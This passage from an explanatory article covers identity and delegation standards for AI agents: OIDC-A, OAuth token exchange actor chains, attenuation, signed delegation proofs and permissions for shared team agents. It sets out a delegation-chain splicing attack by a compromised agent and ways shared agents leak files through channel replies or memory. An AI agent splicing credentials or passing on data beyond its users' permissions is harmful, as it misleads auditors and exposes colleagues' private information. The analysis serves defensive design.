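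Each chat session and each regenerated answer counts as a separate instance in this scheme, so the operator of a popular AI travel agent would have to issue millions of IDs.

For the airline to rely on an ID, four conditions have to hold:

- The ID reaches the airline unaltered.
- Its stated author really wrote it.
- It belongs to the instance that presents it.
- The airline trusts the author.

An encrypted connection and a digital signature provide the first two. The third requires something that ties the agent's requests to the ID, such as a private key that only this instance of the agent holds. Cryptography can't provide the fourth, which is also a problem for the later proposals.

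The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions. A service could limit the number of requests from agents without IDs, but should still let them in. Chan and colleagues later pointed out that a service used by both agents and ordinary software can't easily require an ID from every program. If the airline did so, it would lock out the price-comparison scripts that have always used its booking service.

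### Three tokens for one booking

South and colleagues worked out how an OpenID provider could support agent IDs. With Alice's travel agent, their scheme would work like this:

1. Alice logs in to her OpenID provider, which issues an ordinary ID token about her.
2. She registers the travel agent with the provider as her delegate. The agent's operator could do this in the background when it sets up her copy.
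3. The agent receives an agent-ID token, which describes it.
4. Alice signs a delegation token, which authorizes this agent to act for her within stated limits.
5. The agent presents the tokens to the airline.

South and colleagues don't prescribe field names, but the tokens might contain:

```
User's ID token      signed by login.example
  user:         70451982
  audience:     travel-agent
  expires:      20 February, 09:20

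Agent-ID token       signed by login.example
  agent:        agent-8842
  operator:     travel-agent.example
  limitations:  cannot read images

Delegation token     signed by Alice
  user token:   hash 5c1e...
  agent token:  hash a97b...
  permissions:  book flights, economy, up to EUR 400
  expires:      20 February, 18:00
  revocation:   https://login.example/revoked
```

The paper doesn't say outright that the provider signs the agent-ID token, but it expects the airline to verify the agent with the provider. Before accepting a booking, the airline would check that:

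- the provider's signature on Alice's ID token is valid
- the provider knows agent-8842, and the agent-ID token is valid
- Alice's signature on the delegation token is valid
- the two hashes match the other two tokens
- the delegation has not expired, and Alice has not revoked it
- the booking is within the permissions

The hashes prevent an attacker from mixing tokens. If Mallory copied Alice's delegation token and sent it with an agent-ID token for Mallory's own agent, the second hash would not match. If she copied all three tokens, the hashes would match, and only requiring the sender to prove possession of the agent's private key would stop her. The scheme allows this check because the agent's owner controls its keys.

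The limits in the delegation token may be more useful to Alice than the identities. South and colleagues suggest using a language model to translate her instructions into formal rules, which she then reviews and corrects, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's model. A rule could restrict travel to the week of the April conference. An airline that enforced it would refuse the March booking, whereas the other mechanisms would only help trace the mistake afterwards.

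But the model might put March in the rule. South and colleagues acknowledge that users can miss translation errors and that longer rules are harder to review. If Alice signed without noticing, the airline would have her signed request for the wrong month.

### Objections to the three tokens

Alice probably has no key to sign a delegation token with. OpenID Connect doesn't require one, because the provider does the signing. A passkey contains a private key, but that key signs login challenges from one website, not permissions for an airline to read. The airline would also need to know which public key was Alice's, so the provider would have to vouch for that too.

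According to Kalyanasundaram's 2026 WSO2 position paper, *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, every EU member state has to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet, which could in principle hold Alice's key. More simply, the provider could ask Alice for her approval and sign the statement itself, much as it does in a token exchange. That would be far easier to introduce, but the airline would have the provider's word that Alice agreed instead of her signature.

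The ID token also has the travel agent as its audience, so the airline has to refuse it. The provider could issue another token for the airline, or the agent could sign in separately to every service. South and colleagues admit that separate sign-ins are a significant burden and compare them to setting up a new email program, where the user has to log in to each account again. The agent could skip these sign-ins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the airline would then be less sure that the information was current.

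A related problem is that Alice's ID token expires at 9:20, before the agent books the seat at 9:25. The agent could obtain a new ID token, but its new times would change the hash, so Alice would have to sign another delegation token. However, South and colleagues mention a hash only as an example of a reference. If the delegation token referred to the provider and Alice's identifier instead, it would stay valid when the ID token changed.

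It is much harder to give the airline a reason to trust whoever registered the agent. Alice knows the product's name and perhaps its logo, but not which model it uses or whether its calendar tool works. If the operator registers the agent in the background, she may not even know about it. The provider can sign the description it receives even if it cannot check whether the description is accurate.

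South and colleagues suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers for their agents, or work with an existing provider. These companies would know more than Alice does about which instance was running. But if the travel agent's operator were also the provider, the airline would have to depend on that company's statements in a dispute about the company's own product. A signature prevents the operator from changing its statement later, but not from making a false one. The airline would need an independent auditor or a contract with the operator, neither of which the tokens provide.

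### OpenID Connect for Agents

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, defines many of the details that South and colleagues left open. The provider puts the agent's description and Alice's delegation into a single ID token. Part of the token for Alice's agent might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "agent-8842",
  "agent_type": "assistant",
  "agent_provider": "travel-agent.example",
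  "agent_model": "example-model",
  "agent_instance_id": "run-5f31",
  "delegator_sub": "70451982",
  "delegation_purpose": "Book travel to a conference",
  "delegation_constraints": { "max_price_eur": 400 },
  "delegation_chain": [ {
    "iss": "https://login.example",
    "sub": "70451982",
    "aud": "agent-8842",
    "delegated_at": 1771579200,
    "scope": "flights:search flights:book"
  } ]
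}
```

The type, provider, model, instance and delegator are required. The instance ID is the main improvement in attribution over an ordinary client ID. Alice doesn't need a signing key, because the OpenID provider signs the result after she logs in and authorizes the delegation.

The delegation chain lists every transfer of authority in order, beginning with Alice. An airline that receives a chain has to:

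1. check that the dates are in order
2. check that it trusts the issuer of each step
3. check that the recipient of each step is the delegator in the next
4. check that no step grants more than the delegator had
5. enforce any constraints
6. check the signature of any step that has its own
7. apply its own policy, such as a maximum number of steps

These rules are more precise than anything in South and colleagues' paper, but they depend on optional parts. The chain is optional, and delegator_sub identifies only the most recent delegator. If the travel agent passed the hotel search to another agent and the provider left out the chain, the hotel would see the travel agent as the delegator, and the token would no longer identify Alice. Separate signatures on the steps are also optional. Without them, the hotel has to trust the last issuer's account of all the earlier steps.

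The constraints also need a shared vocabulary, because the airline can't enforce a limit that its software doesn't recognize. In this example, max_price_eur is an invented name, and another provider might call the same limit "budget".

OIDC-A also changes which claims identify the user and the agent. In a token exchange, sub identifies Alice and the actor claim identifies the agent. In OIDC-A, delegator_sub identifies Alice, so sub presumably identifies the agent. An airline that looks up customers by iss and sub would search for an account belonging to agent-8842 and find none. The specification also doesn't fully solve the audience problem. Services that the agent calls are supposed to read these ID tokens, but the specification doesn't explain how the airline's booking service would become the audience of one.

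A further field, agent_attestation, can contain cryptographic evidence of which software is running. The specification defines an attestation endpoint, which a service can use to help check that evidence, and another endpoint that lists the agent's capabilities. The attestation endpoint returns a signed reply with the agent's provider, model and version, which the airline could keep in case of a dispute.

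### Who has adopted these proposals

Despite its name and version number, OIDC-A isn't an OpenID Foundation standard, and no standards body appears to have adopted it. Nagabhushanaradhya is its only author and publishes it from a personal code repository. South's white paper for the foundation, which Nagabhushanaradhya co-wrote, calls it a proposal.

The OpenID Foundation's community group on identity and AI leaves protocol development to formal working groups, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page. The same page lists how an agent should prove its identity to outside servers among the gaps that nobody has yet described well. The foundation's technical work addresses related problems. It is developing an extension for acting on someone's behalf, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and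 agentic AI*. In June 2026 its AuthZEN working group approved two drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers actions that need an approval or another step before a policy can allow them, and the other covers permission to use tools through the Model Context Protocol.

*OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an alternative to OIDC-A's fields for ID tokens. Its fields cover the agent's identity, owner and capabilities, and whether it has passed compliance screening. Sharif submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft and revised it in August. If Alice's provider used one set of fields and her employer's provider used the other, the airline would have to support both.

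A different agent identity framework does have an institutional home at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which received it as a donation. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name for the framework. The IETF may also take up part of the problem. According to Flanagan, its November meeting included an exploratory session on tracing how agents delegate and interact.

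### Registration and anonymous clients

An agent's ID can be no more reliable than the information the provider had when it registered the agent. OIDC-A adds fields for the agent's provider, models and capabilities to Dynamic Client Registration, an existing OAuth method. In the open form of this method, a program sends the server a name, a return address and other details, and the server replies with a client ID without checking who sent the details. Mallory's program could register as "Travel Agent", and Alice would see that name on the consent screen.

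MCP originally relied on open registration so that a new agent could connect to a server it had never dealt with. Open registration allows the anonymous clients that South warns about, and it also lets an attacker overload the server with registrations.

MCP has since moved away from the method in two steps. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) made it optional and recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client ID is a web address. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) deprecated open registration and kept it only for older servers. An agent should now use an ID that it has arranged with the server in advance, if it has one, and otherwise a metadata document. The travel agent's document might be:

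```
{
  "client_id": "https://travel-agent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://travel-agent.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
  "jwks_uri": "https://travel-agent.example/keys.json"
}
```

The authorization server downloads the document and checks that the client_id inside it exactly matches the document's address. It also checks that the document lists the return address in the agent's request. If Mallory copied the document to her own website, she would have to change the client_id to her own address. If she used the real address, the server would send Alice's authorization code to the real operator. A Model Context Protocol proposal for the change says trust now "flows from the client's domain".

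Mallory could still put "Travel Agent" as the name in a document at her domain, so the consent screen should show the domain as well. The method is also weaker for an agent that runs on Alice's computer. The specification's sample document gives a return address on the user's machine and requires no client authentication. Another program on that machine could use the same public client ID and receive the code meant for the agent. An agent that runs on the operator's servers can avoid this by authenticating with a private key, as in the document above.

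| Registration method | Client ID | Same ID at every service | What the server learns about the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open dynamic registration | A string from the server | No | Only what the program claims |
| Metadata document | A web address | Yes | Which domain hosts the document |
| Registration in advance | Usually a string from the server | No | Whatever it asked for at sign-up |

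The third column matters for the gap that Chan and colleagues described. If the airline and the hotel both accept metadata documents, they see the same client ID for the travel agent, so they can compare their records of faulty bookings and find out that the same software is involved. They still can't tell the agent's instances apart or trace sub-agents.

Kalyanasundaram lists dynamic registration as a way for agents to register themselves while running, but also requires every agent to have an owner, a person or team who is liable for what it does. Open registration can't guarantee this, because a program can name anyone as its owner. A company could guarantee it for its own agents by having an administrator approve each registration.

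### Extending the standards or starting again

People working on agent identity disagree about whether to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect or design something new. The OpenID Foundation favours extension. Its *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* argues that current standards already secure many uses of agents within one organisation or with a user's own data, and that billions of logins have tested them. *AI-Auth (2026)*, an IETF draft, also builds on existing standards. It treats an agent as a kind of running software and combines those standards to identify it, so that new work can concentrate on what they lack.

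Kalyanasundaram would accept a new mechanism only when the existing ones can't meet a particular requirement. He doesn't defend current practice, in which many agents use shared service accounts that often have no designated owner. But OAuth can already express delegation, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, can record an agent's owner and close its account when the company retires it.

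The best argument for these proposals is that they would reduce fragmentation. South notes that Microsoft, Okta and others already sell identity systems for agents, and that these systems have limited interoperability. An agent might eventually need dozens of identities, and developers would have to build and secure a separate connection for each system. An airline that already checks OpenID Connect tokens could support a few more fields much more cheaply than a new protocol for every AI company.

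Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending human identity systems will not be enough, and that identity for agents "must be designed from first principles". A provider that authenticates Alice on two different days authenticates the same person, but an agent can keep the same credentials while its model, instructions or tools change. Its operator can also copy it along with its credentials, and two copies may respond differently to the same request.

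The best argument for these proposals is that current methods authenticate the container but not its contents. Suppose the operator registers a travel agent on Monday and installs a faulty calendar tool on Thursday. On Friday the agent still has valid tokens and the right key, but it books the wrong month. Even an instance ID doesn't help much if the operator replaces the tool without changing the ID.

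This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the existing standards are the wrong starting point, since Alice's own login doesn't guarantee that she will type the right month either. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to them invalidates the identity. A provider could put the same hash in an OpenID Connect token, but it would be hard to prove that the hash matched the software actually running.

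They also rate the existing standards more favorably in their survey than in their conclusion. They say that SAML, an older login standard, fails for agents, but OAuth partly works and handles a single delegation well. They report that the payments company Block already combines OAuth with standards for identifying running software. In the end they recommend foundational research, which may well be necessary but doesn't provide a system the airline could install.

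The case for extension is weakest when an agent crosses from one organisation to another, as its supporters largely concede. South says that existing frameworks work well within a single trust domain but may fall short across several. Kalyanasundaram goes further and writes that when an agent calls another organisation's service, its identity provider "means nothing to the receiver". This overstates the problem for Alice if she uses a provider that the airline already accepts, but it is accurate for an agent from a company the airline has never heard of. Kalyanasundaram proposes that the agent carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the receiver can check without a shared provider. The airline would still have to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed them.

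## Agents that delegate to other agents

An airline or hotel has even more parties to trust when the travel agent hands part of its job to other agents. Suppose Alice has let it search for hotels in Lisbon and book one for up to €500. It passes the search to a second agent that specialises in hotels, and that agent calls a third, a room finder run by another company. The room finder checks a hotel's booking service for free rooms. The hotel deals directly only with the room finder, although the travel agent is the only one Alice chose.

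### Reading a nested actor claim

Token exchange can record all three agents by nesting one actor claim inside another. If every exchange goes through Alice's provider, the hotel might receive a token with these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://api.hotel.example",
  "sub": "70451982",
  "scope": "hotels:search",
  "exp": 1771579860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://room-finder.example",
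    "act": {
      "sub": "https://hotel-agent.example",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://travel-agent.example"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The agents appear in reverse order. The outermost act identifies the room finder, which is making the current request, and the innermost identifies the travel agent, which acted first. Jones and colleagues explain that a chain like this can grow when one program receives a token from another and exchanges it for a token that works at the next service. The authorization server puts the new actor on the outside and keeps the earlier ones inside.

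The chain may not be a complete list of the agents involved. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nesting but has no common rules for extending, preserving or checking a chain. One server might drop the earlier names, while another might list the hotel agent twice because that agent exchanged its token twice.

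Under the rules Prasad and colleagues propose, an agent joins the chain only when it calls another service. An agent that received Alice's travel dates and only leaked them would never appear. Each token also shows only one path, so if the travel agent had sent the same search to four other agents, their names would be in other tokens. The proposal gives all the tokens from one job a shared identifier, which would help an investigator connect the paths.

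### What the hotel can verify

Jones and colleagues say that when the hotel decides whether to grant access, it may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the hotel has blocked hotel-agent.example for making fake reservations. It can see that name in Alice's token, but it must judge the request as if the name weren't there. It could still block the room finder for working with that agent, or complain to the provider.

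The rule makes sense because the hotel can check very little. It can verify the provider's signature and, if the token is bound to a key, that the sender holds that key. But it has no signed statement from the travel agent or the hotel agent, whose names are just text the provider wrote. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise object that the server builds the actor claim alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. They add that the claim omits the limits that applied at each step.

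The room finder's company may also have its own authorization server. The IETF specification for crossing organisational boundaries repeats the same exchange at each one, so a long chain can involve several issuers. The last issuer copies the history it received, and the hotel sees only that issuer's signature. The hotel therefore relies on the last issuer's honesty and its judgement of the earlier issuers. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens were meant for a single trust domain and a few hops, and can't adequately express or verify authority that agents keep passing on.

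The hotel may not need any of this information for a search. Flanagan observes that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. The delegation chain becomes important when something goes wrong, because the hotel will then want to know about the earlier actors that the standard treats as informational.

### How unrelated steps can end up in one chain

The nested names have no signatures of their own, so a dishonest issuer can write any delegation history it likes. Chhaya (2026) argues in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* that an honest but careless issuer can also sign a false history.

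Suppose an attacker has taken over the hotel agent, which works for many customers. It sends the authorization server a genuine token about Alice together with a genuine credential for a payment agent that has only ever worked for Bob. The server checks the two separately, finds both valid, and issues a token in which the payment agent acts for Alice, with the hotel agent as the previous actor. The token names real agents and its signature is correct, but the delegation it records never happened. Someone reading the hotel's log would blame the payment agent's operator for whatever the attacker did with the token.

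This happens because the standard doesn't require the server to check that both inputs belong to the same task. Chhaya analyzed the text of the standard, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini, and doesn't report an attack on a running system. Chhaya therefore identifies a missing requirement but doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable. The standard, by Jones and colleagues, lets servers refuse an exchange, and a server with a strict policy would refuse this one.

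The closest real case that Chhaya cites is a 2025 vulnerability in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. A back-end service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from. Accepting a genuine token where it didn't belong is a similar mistake, though not the same attack.

Chhaya argues that earlier actors in a delegation chain matter even though they are only informational, because companies log this information and auditors rely on it. This seems right, since a rule about access decisions does not protect the accuracy of a log.

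The may_act field in Alice's token would help, because it wouldn't name the payment agent. On the OAuth mailing list, Ayesha (2026) asked whether a server should check both may_act and the token's audience or whether one is enough. Chhaya had already noted in an analysis that a server can use may_act to confirm who the actor is, but not that the actor's credential came from the same task. An attacker who controlled a listed agent could therefore still join unrelated steps. A server that kept its own record of delegations and compared each chain with it would give better protection, as would a signed receipt for every step.

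### Attenuation

Even a truthful chain would be dangerous if the room finder could do more than Alice allowed. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow permissions but never widen them. Otsuka and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing sub-agents from accumulating powers that the human never authorised. In Alice's case, the permissions should be:

| Agent | Search | Book | Price limit |
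| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel agent | Yes | Yes | €500 |
| Hotel agent | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Room finder | Yes | No | Not applicable |

If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the sets of actions the three agents are allowed to take, attenuation requires *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁. A service that knew all three sets could enforce this itself by allowing only actions that are in all three sets, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ *P*₃. If a faulty server gave the room finder permission to book, the service would still let it only search, because the hotel agent never had permission to book.

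The hotel can't do this calculation from the token above, which contains only the room finder's permissions. The hotel has to trust that the issuer compared them with the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting permissions and lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they don't require every exchange to narrow permissions. South lists the lack of clear ways to narrow permissions among the main risks when agents create sub-agents. The OIDC-A chain that Nagabhushanaradhya proposes would let the hotel make the comparison itself.

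Attenuation doesn't cap Alice's total spending either. The travel agent could let two other agents each book a room for up to €500. If both booked one for €450, Alice would owe €900, even though neither agent was given more authority than the travel agent had. To prevent that, someone, such as the company that charges her card, has to keep a running total.

Comparing permissions automatically is also harder than it looks in set notation. An OAuth scope is a list of words separated by spaces, and each service chooses its own words. A server can easily confirm that "hotels:search" is in "hotels:search hotels:book". But the room finder's company might call the same permission "inventory.read". A strict program that compares the words would then find no match and refuse a harmless search.

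The two companies could agree on a translation table:

| Alice's provider | Room finder's company |
| --- | --- |
| hotels:search | inventory.read |
| hotels:book | reservations.write |

Somebody has to decide whether the permissions in each row are equivalent, and may get it wrong. If "inventory.read" also gives access to the rates hotels have negotiated with corporate customers, the translation has widened Alice's permission. Price limits have the same problem, because €500 could be per night or per stay, with or without tax. Otsuka and colleagues list the lack of any mapping between scopes and agents' capabilities as one of OAuth's main limitations.

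### Nested claims with signed steps

Prasad and colleagues would keep the nested actor claim and let each agent add evidence of its own. In the "declared" version of their proposal, the hotel still relies on the issuer's word. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs a proof of its step, and the token contains a short value that depends on all the proofs so far. In simplified form, with H as a hash function and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ as the proofs of the three agents:

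*c*₁ = H(*c*₀, *p*₁)

*c*₂ = H(*c*₁, *p*₂)

*c*₃ = H(*c*₂, *p*₃)

If somebody later replaced the travel agent's proof *p*₁, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ would all change. An auditor who had the proofs could tell that they no longer matched the value in the hotel's token. The method therefore works only if somebody keeps the proofs.

Either version can disclose the whole chain, part of it, or only the current actor. For example, the travel agent's company might not want the hotel to know which search firms it uses. Chhaya objects that with ordinary nested claims, nobody can tell whether an issuer shortened a chain for privacy or an attacker assembled it. Signed proofs would let an auditor check the hidden steps later.

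A delegation chain can be genuine and still carry the wrong instructions. If the conference is in April and the hotel receives a search for March, all three signatures may still be valid. Liu and colleagues want the chain to record the limits at each step as well as the names. If those limits included the travel dates, the hotel could see which agent had changed the month.

### Transaction tokens

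A transaction token carries the details of one request through a single organisation's internal services. When the room finder's request arrives, the hotel's entry point could exchange the access token for a transaction token that describes a room search for Alice in Lisbon from 14 to 17 March. The hotel's availability and pricing services would then pass the same token along. An attacker who took over the pricing service couldn't change the search into a booking without invalidating the token's signature.

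Transaction tokens work inside one organisation, so they can't carry the delegation chain from Alice's travel agent to the hotel. They also don't list every service that has handled them, since a token normally stays the same as it passes between services. McGuinness proposes using one structure for the actor claim in access tokens, grants between organisations and transaction tokens. The hotel's internal services could then record the same three agents as its entry point did.

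### Credentials that each holder can narrow

A different design lets an agent restrict its own credential and pass it on without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with the same kind of authentication code that OpenID 2.0 uses. With *k* as the issuer's secret key, Alice's permission could travel like this:

1. The issuer computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "hotels for Alice, up to €500") and gives the travel agent the text and *s*₀.
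2. The travel agent adds "search only" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "search only"). It gives the hotel agent both texts and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The hotel agent adds "Lisbon only", computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "Lisbon only") and gives the room finder the three texts and *s*₂.
4. The hotel, or a server that knows *k*, repeats the calculations and compares the result with *s*₂.

The room finder can add further restrictions but can't remove "search only", because it doesn't have the *s*₀ needed to compute a valid code without that restriction. Attenuation therefore follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on a carefully run server.

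Macaroons are much weaker evidence of who acted. Anyone who held *s*₁ could have added "Lisbon only", and whoever checks the credential could have forged it, as with any shared key. Biscuit, a newer format, prevents such forgery with public-key signatures, but it normally signs each restriction with a throwaway key, which doesn't identify the agent either. For attribution, every agent has to sign with a key that others can link to its name. UCAN, another such format, identifies each delegator by its public key, but the hotel still needs a reliable way to find out which company the key belongs to.

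### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Who signs | Issuer needed for each delegation | Growth with each agent | Effect of withdrawing the hotel agent's permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested claims | The last issuer | Yes | One name | The issuer can refuse new exchanges, but existing tokens may work until they expire |
| Nested claims with signed steps | The last issuer, and each agent for its own step | Yes | One proof to keep, plus the name if disclosed | The same |
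| Transaction token | One service in the organisation | No, only when the request arrives | None | The token has no separate links, but usually expires within minutes |
| Credential narrowed by its holders | The issuer, then each holder | No | One restriction, usually with a signature | Every later step becomes invalid once the hotel learns of the withdrawal |

The results in the last column depend on how quickly the hotel learns of a withdrawal, as with any token that a service checks locally. If each step has its own identifier, the issuer can withdraw one step without cancelling everything Alice has authorised. OIDC-A makes this identifier optional.

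With current signatures, a delegation chain can grow fairly long before token size becomes a problem. By a rough calculation, each nested name in Alice's token adds about 60 characters, and a separately signed step in the OIDC-A format would add about 420 with a common elliptic-curve signature. The Apache web server by default rejects a header line longer than 8,190 bytes, which leaves room for more than a hundred names or about 17 signed steps. Signatures that resist quantum computers would take up much more of that space. The smallest signature in the US standard ML-DSA is 2,420 bytes, or about 4,300 characters once embedded in another token, so two signed steps would exceed Apache's limit. Storing the proofs outside the token, as Prasad and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

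For Alice's booking, signed steps seem the best choice, because three agents can easily contact an issuer and the hotel may later need to know who did what. Credentials that holders can narrow are suited to a system in which agents create hundreds of short-lived helpers and contacting an issuer would slow them down. But none of these designs is yet a common standard for long chains. Otsuka and colleagues call the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains the central gap in accountability. Bu (2026) also warns in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* that a single token combining the user's authority, the agent's identity and the delegation history can imply more accountability than the recipient can verify.

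### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

A token doesn't contain what Alice typed or how each agent interpreted it, so even a perfect chain might not explain the wrong month. In May 2026, Kühlewind, Henk Birkholz and Pam Dingle proposed that the IETF form a working group on records of these details (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). Their draft charter distinguishes a user's interactions with an agent, such as prompts and approvals, from the agent's interactions with other systems, such as tool calls and delegation to other agents. The group would create ways to connect the two across organisations.

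The charter lists four kinds of output:

- an architecture for auditing agents
- common formats for audit records, covering identity, delegation and changes in permission
- extensions that let existing protocols such as HTTP and OAuth carry audit information
- advice on deployment and privacy

It leaves auditing policies and compliance rules to others. An accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an investigator reconstruct the path from the user's intent to the final action. For Alice's hotel, the investigator would match her original message about the conference with the travel agent's instructions to the hotel agent, and so on down to the search for March.

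The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject has enough interest and a clear enough scope for a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of solutions. It allotted 15 minutes to use cases from end users, cloud provisioning, and the auditing of audio and text, and 30 minutes to open discussion of the scope and charter. As of early December, the IETF does not appear to have decided to form a working group.

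A working group would also have to deal with agents that don't use OAuth at every step. In response to the May proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key. If the room finder logged in to the hotel's website with its company's password, the hotel would not receive the token naming Alice and the other two agents.

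## Agents with several users or an absent user

A delegation chain starts with one person, however many agents it names. An ID token has a single subject, who logged in at a stated time, and OAuth permissions also come from one person. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a whole team. The newer token formats also name a single user, in sub for a token exchange and in delegator_sub for OIDC-A. A single login is also a poor fit for an agent that keeps working after its user has left.

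### Whose permissions a shared agent uses

Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla plan the conference trip in a team chat channel, where all three can instruct the travel agent and read its answers. Their employer keeps three files. File A lists staff salaries, which determine travel allowances, file B is the conference schedule, and file C is a hotel contract. Alice may open A and B, Ben may open B and C, and Carla may open only B, so Ben and Carla must not see A, and Alice and Carla must not see C.

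| Permissions the agent uses | What leaks | What it blocks | Name in the file server's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union, {A, B, C} | A to Ben and Carla, C to Alice and Carla | Nothing | Whoever's token opened the file |
| Intersection, {B} | Nothing | Alice from A, Ben from C | The requester, if the agent passes on the name |
| The requester's, with answers in the channel | The same as the union, once Alice has asked about A and Ben about C | Nothing | The requester |
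| The agent's own account, here with B and C | C to Alice and Carla | Alice from A | The agent |

An agent that holds all three people's tokens and tries each until a file opens effectively has the union of their permissions, which a company would be unlikely to choose on purpose. When Carla asks about salaries, the agent uses Alice's token, and the log shows Alice opening the salary file.

South wants a standard way to compute the intersection of the users' permissions. In the white paper's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel and reveals salaries that only the officer may see. Limiting the agent to this intersection would prevent the leak, but the intersection can shrink as people join the channel. If a contractor who can't open any of the files joined, the agent couldn't open them either. The limit also doesn't protect old answers, because someone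 who joins next month can scroll back to them.

If the agent uses the requester's permissions, the file server correctly checks Alice's access, but the agent then leaks the information by posting her answer where Ben and Carla can read it. Alation's *Security and permissions*, the documentation for a data assistant in Slack, describes this arrangement. Each person connects with their own token, but in public mode the whole channel sees the replies. A better rule would treat reading and posting separately. The agent could open A with Alice's permissions, post only what everyone in the channel may see, and send her the rest privately.

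### What the agent remembers

Even private replies don't prevent a leak if the agent has a memory that all three people share:

1. On Monday, Alice privately asks what the team's travel allowances are. The agent opens A with her token and saves a summary, including two salaries.
2. On Tuesday, Ben asks for a budget based on the conference schedule. The agent opens B with his token.
3. The agent finds Monday's summary in its memory and uses it to answer Ben.

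The file server authorised both requests correctly, and its log shows Alice opening A and Ben opening B. Ben now knows two salaries, but the server could not have denied him access to A because it never received a request from him for that file.

Separate memories for each person would prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), its shared agents keep one memory per user in ChatGPT and one per channel in Slack, and don't combine them. A channel memory still lets Alice's information reach Ben if both use the same channel. Labeling each memory with the people who may read all of its sources would be more precise. A summary of A and B would get the label {Alice} ∩ {Alice, Ben, Carla} = {Alice}, and the agent would leave it out of its answer to Ben. The labels would have to be updated whenever file permissions changed.

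The conversation also serves as memory. Enterpret, which makes a tool for analysing customer feedback, warns users that content fetched through a personal connection stays in the session history, where anyone who can view the shared session can read it.

### What current products do

Workplace software had a version of this problem before AI agents. *Beyond the Scope*, a 2025 study of add-ons for shared documents, describes workspaces that check both the permissions an add-on's installer granted and the installer's own role when the add-on opens a file. Some agents still work this way. Gumloop's *How Do I Roll Out an Agent to My Whole Team* explains that its shared agents normally use the credentials of whoever calls them, but an agent started automatically by a new message in the channel runs under the identity of the person who set up that trigger. If Alice set up the trigger and Carla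 posts the message, the log could attribute the agent's actions to Alice.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's agents can use each person's own connection. In Slack, they generally use a shared connection or one that the agent's builder set up, because Slack can't pause the work to authenticate each person. For shared connections, OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person.

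Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues against having an agent act as the user in a shared channel, because no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. Claude Tag, the company's agent for Slack, has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what it can reach from each channel. Someone who can't open a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, if the channel has access. Administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see. That works for Alice's team, because Carla's only file is B. But if Carla left, Alice and Ben would have two files each and still share only B, so limiting the channel to either person's files would expose one that the other may not see.

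Anthropic also plans to check that both the channel and the requester have access. This would stop Carla from getting the salary file by asking for it, but Alice could still expose it by asking for it in front of Carla.

In the same article, Anthropic wrote that shared channels involve no personal credentials. The product's documentation describes an exception. If Alice allows it, Claude uses her own connections for the requests she makes in a channel. She can choose to review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic acknowledges that the check doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access she does.

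Checking the person and the agent separately also improves the log. CNOE, an open-source project, checks whether the user may use the agent and whether the agent may call the tool, and records both identities. This is about the best attribution that current products offer, although it doesn't control who reads the agent's answer.

### Changing the subject during a task

An agent may also work for Alice in one step and for her employer in the next. Suppose the employer's travel agent compares the company's negotiated fares every night, then books Alice's seat. It reads the fares for the employer, and Alice may have no right to see them. The booking is in her name and uses her airline account. The agent therefore needs two tokens:

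```
Compare company fares              Book the seat
  sub: travel-agent.example          sub: 70451982
  act: (none)                        act: travel-agent.example
```

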